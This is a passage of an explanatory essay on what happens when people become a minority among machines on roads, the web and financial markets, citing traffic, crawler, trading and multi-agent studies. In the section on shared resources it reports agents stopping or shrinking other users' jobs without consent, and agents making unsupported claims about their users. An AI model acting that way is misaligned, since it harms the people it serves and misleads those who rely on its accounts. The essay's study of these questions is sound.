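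**Physical danger.** In the game of chicken, if a crash has a payoff of −20, a driver pushes in unless the chance that the other car won't give way is above 5 per cent. If the worst outcome is a failed booking with a payoff of −2, the threshold is 50 per cent. People have more reason to push software agents, and an agent has to refuse more often to deter them. But the agent can refuse without hurting anybody, so the experiments in which people played for money with fair or selfish agents are probably a better guide to software than to driving.

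**Speed limits.** People and automated cars drive at much the same speed, while software can be far faster than people. Suppose two agents settle a question in 1 second, but any exchange involving a person takes 5 minutes. If participants meet at random, the average exchange takes

α² · 1 + (1 − α²) · 300 seconds.

The average exchange takes 225 seconds at α = 0.5, 58 seconds at α = 0.9 and 1 second at α = 1. Replacing the last people, who make up a tenth of participants at α = 0.9, therefore makes the average exchange 58 times as fast, whereas the same step on the road increased capacity by 19 per cent. The pressure to remove the last people could be much stronger in software, although it is weaker if agents can do other work while they wait for a reply.

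Software is often harder to trace than a robotaxi, which has a number plate and an operator that must report its collisions. This weakens every remedy that depends on knowing who is responsible, including fines and refusing to cooperate with someone who cheated last time. Even knowing the owner may not reveal what a program is for. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that over a third of the activity of web crawlers, programs that read pages automatically, comes from crawlers that mix purposes such as search and AI training.

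**Ease of copying.** An operator needs years to build thousands of cars but can copy an agent in minutes, so the danger that every machine makes the same choice is greater with software. In the 2026 paper *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents with identical prompts each chose between two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. After learning that the larger service was working again, all nine chose it in all 24 trials of one set-up, so they completed six jobs and left the smaller service idle. If each had picked the smaller one with a probability of one quarter, they would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

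A person can leave a website in a second, but many car owners can't afford to replace their car. Being able to leave easily makes people less likely to get stuck among machines that treat them badly. But some services are harder to leave, such as the only clinic in town. If only some people can leave, the last to remain will be those with no alternative, like drivers who have no affordable robotaxi nearby.

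### Are people already a minority on the web?

Whether people are a minority on the web depends on what one counts. The best-known figures come from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web. PPC Land reports Cloudflare's figure for web pages, and TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figure for requests of every kind. Imperva, a security company, bases the estimate in its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) on the traffic it defends.

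| What is counted | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for web pages, June 2026 (Cloudflare) | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| All web requests, third quarter of 2026 (Cloudflare) | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Web traffic in 2025 (Imperva) | 53% | 47% |

The first two figures can both be right, because when a person opens a page, the browser also requests pictures and scripts, while a crawler may take only the text. The figures for June are consistent if a person's page view produces about 2.5 times as many requests as a machine's.

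Agents can make most of the requests without being most of the participants. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen points out that a research agent may run 20 searches to answer one question. If people research nine out of ten questions themselves, with one search each, and give the other to such an agent, the agent makes 20 of the 29 searches, or 69 per cent. By TechnologyChecker's count, only 3.7 per cent of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026 responded to something a user had just done, while 47.6 per cent was for training models. But Cloudflare says that crawling in response to users increased more than 15-fold in 2025.

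So far, people have stayed on the web but changed how they use it. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes Padilla, Lam and colleagues' study of 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their searches hardly changed for about five months, then fell to 21.7 per cent below their average before chatbot use. Total browsing stayed about the same, and the 500 largest sites had no significant loss, but visits to the small sites that made up the bottom quarter of traffic fell by 41.8 per cent.

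The harm fell more on publishers than on readers. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40 per cent in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories of site. Business Insider, whose search traffic fell by 55 per cent in three years, cut 21 per cent of its staff. Publishers and their staff resemble taxi drivers more than motorists, because they lost income when their customers started using a machine.

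Website owners, unlike pedestrians, can turn a machine away without risking injury. According to TechnologyChecker, 37 per cent of crawler requests ended in an error in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. Some of those requests were for missing pages, but such a large rise suggests that many sites now block crawlers. Blocking is harder when the crawler's owner also controls access to customers. Google uses the same crawler for search and AI, so a site that blocks it may disappear from search results. In June 2026, Britain's competition authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, and gave it up to nine months to comply.

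TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports Cloudflare's forecast for web traffic. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so it benefits if website owners believe the forecast. Even if the forecast is right, the human share of requests could become tiny without fewer people using the web.

### Financial markets

Software has done much of the trading in financial markets for years, but the available figures separate individual investors from firms rather than people from machines. *Retail Trading Insights* (2025), by the American stock exchange operator MEMX, estimates that individuals account for 30 to 37 per cent of daily share trading in the United States. *Market Rally Helps US Stock Turnover To Top $1T A Day* (Shekhawat, 2026) cites a lower estimate of nearly 20 per cent, up from low single digits before the pandemic. Individuals may trade through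 software and firms may employ human traders, so neither figure shows how much trading is automated.

The increase is still evidence that people don't always leave once machines are common. Part of the reason may be that individuals rarely trade directly with the fastest machines. According to MEMX, most trades by individuals happen off the exchanges, through wholesalers that specialise in them. This is a little like giving human drivers their own lane, except that the wholesalers also hope to profit from the individuals whose orders they handle.

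Individuals do much worse in India's market for equity derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on share prices. Patankar and Rath (2026) analysed this market for the Indian regulator in *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)*. In the year to March 2026, 87.7 per cent of individuals lost money after costs. The number trading fell by 18 per cent, from 10.6 million the year before to 8.8 million. About 4.6 million of the previous year's traders, or 43 per cent, didn't trade at all.

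Before costs, individuals lost about 720 billion rupees, which matches the total profits reported for the other main groups. Firms trading with their own money made 440 billion of those profits. "Algo entities" earned 99 per cent of the profits of those firms and of foreign investors. But Patankar and Rath count any trader who made even one algorithmic trade in a year as an algo entity, so the figure doesn't show that algorithms earned the money. Individuals also did badly in such markets long before today's AI. A 2009 study of South Korean futures, which Patankar and Rath cite, found that about three quarters of individual day traders lost money.

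A trading firm that profits from individuals' mistakes loses income when they leave the market, whereas a fleet operator gains road space when the last human drivers leave. When individuals' losses before costs fell by 26 per cent, the profits of all the main winning groups fell too. The danger is that trading firms will encourage people to stay when they would be better off leaving. The regulator had tightened its rules and the government had raised the tax on trades, but Patankar and Rath don't claim that these measures caused people to leave.

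### One agent each, or one agent for everyone?

People who meet machines online may increasingly send their own agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when every user has a separate agent and all the agents draw on one shared resource. It used five recent language models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients needing urgent appointments at a clinic that was already full, groups sharing a food order or a booking, and programmers competing to get their changes into a software release before a deadline.

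Paliskara and colleagues compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |
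| Software release | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |

In the group orders, the coordinator met one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Without messages, the separate agents achieved 7 per cent of the best possible result on the computing budget.

The agents failed in different ways. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, the special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but often after that agent had committed to the purchase.

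Simple rules fixed much of this. When software blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 46 per cent when nothing changed. At the clinic, three instructions about booking urgent patients raised the separate agents' success rate to 95.3 per cent, higher than the coordinator's. A single agent's advantage therefore comes partly from having clear priorities, which separate agents can also have.

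The results fit the route-choice simulations, where human drivers seemed to do better with one large operator than with many cars that each minimised their own travel time. But a coordinator serves the group, and a patient whose appointment it moves might prefer an agent that would argue for keeping it. The experiments also included nobody acting on their own behalf, so they can't show how a patient who telephones the clinic would fare against 50 agents that check the calendar every second.

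*Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that designing coordination in advance is impractical when different companies build and deploy agents independently. It proposes letting agents adjust their goals and form coalitions as they go. The clinic experiment suggests that instructions written in advance can work very well, but Paliskara's team was able to give them to every agent. A clinic can't do that when patients bring their own agents, though it can still build rules into its booking system.

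### Does a represented person still take part?

*From Human Negotiation to Agent Negotiation* (Jansen, 2026) proposes giving every road user a personal agent. The agent would learn its user's preferences, such as how large a gap they want near pedestrians or how willing they are to accept a delay. It would then negotiate with other agents at merges and crossings within shared safety rules. Afterwards it might tell its user that it had yielded early to keep a comfortable margin. Jansen hasn't built or tested such an agent.

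The proposal could help the driver on the slip road in the earlier example, where a platoon let in an automated car that radioed ahead but refused a human driver who couldn't. If the driver's phone sent the same message, the platoon would let them in too, and they could still drive themselves. Drivers without such a phone would still have to wait. Jansen accepts that many road users won't have an agent, so the machines must still be able to infer from people's movements what they want.

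Agents might also misrepresent their users. If a platoon makes room for whoever would lose the most time, every agent has a reason to say that its user is in a hurry. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, agents made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the runs with Claude models. Claude Opus 5 judged which claims were unsupported, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human judgements. Jansen suggests limiting what an agent may do separately from how it communicates, but a limit on actions won't stop an agent from exaggerating.

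Whether a person represented by an agent still counts as a participant depends on the purpose of the count. They aren't part of the human minority as defined here, because they no longer act for themselves. If everyone sent an agent, α would reach 1 even though every person's interests were still at stake. People would also lose the practice that maintains conventions such as taking turns. Jansen warns that they could lose their sense of control and find it hard to understand why something happened.

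A client with a lawyer is still a party to the case, though. The client decides what to ask for, can reject a settlement, and can hire somebody else. A personal agent could offer the same control over a rent negotiation by waiting for approval before it signs. It can't wait for approval during a two-second merge, so its user can only set a policy beforehand and complain afterwards. That user has a say in the outcome but takes no part in the encounter. The comparison with a lawyer also fails if the company that supplies the agent works for the other side, which could easily happen if a few companies supply most agents.

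### Would institutions still attend to people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do more of this work at lower cost, competition will push organisations to use it. They will then have less reason to consider what people want, and people will have less power to resist, since strikes achieve little when employers don't need the workers. The losses can also reinforce each other, because companies that depend less on people can lobby for laws in their own favour.

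The traffic models contain a small version of this argument, since operators and road authorities gain more from excluding each human driver as fewer remain. But those drivers are a minority among people, and passengers can outvote them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people as a whole become less necessary, and they would keep all the votes unless machines were allowed to vote too. For the argument to hold, voters would have to be able to lose control of a government that no longer relied on their work or taxes. This is possible, but traffic research provides no evidence for it.

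The web provides a little evidence. Weiss and colleagues write that publishers increasingly design their content for AI systems as well as for human visitors. Publishers still do this mainly to reach the people who use those systems. Regulators have also intervened on people's behalf, in India for individual traders and in Britain for publishers. Both governments still depend heavily on human workers and taxpayers, so these cases don't show what would happen if they didn't.

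One reply to the argument is that institutions often look after people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners and children. But pensioners vote, and both groups have relatives whose work matters, so their treatment may not show how a government would behave if it needed nobody's work. Another reply is that people could own the machines and live on the profits, but this would preserve their influence only if ownership was widespread and governments kept enforcing property rights. Personal agents could also help people keep track of what institutions do and object to it, provided the agents were loyal to their users.

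People may keep their bargaining power longer than their share of the work suggests. Suppose a process has ten steps, and each is automated independently with probability α. The chance that at least one step still needs a person is 1 − α¹⁰, which is 65 per cent at α = 0.9 and about 10 per cent at α = 0.99. A strike could therefore stop most such processes even if machines did nine tenths of the work. But the remaining human steps would be the slowest, so employers would have the strongest reason to automate them next.
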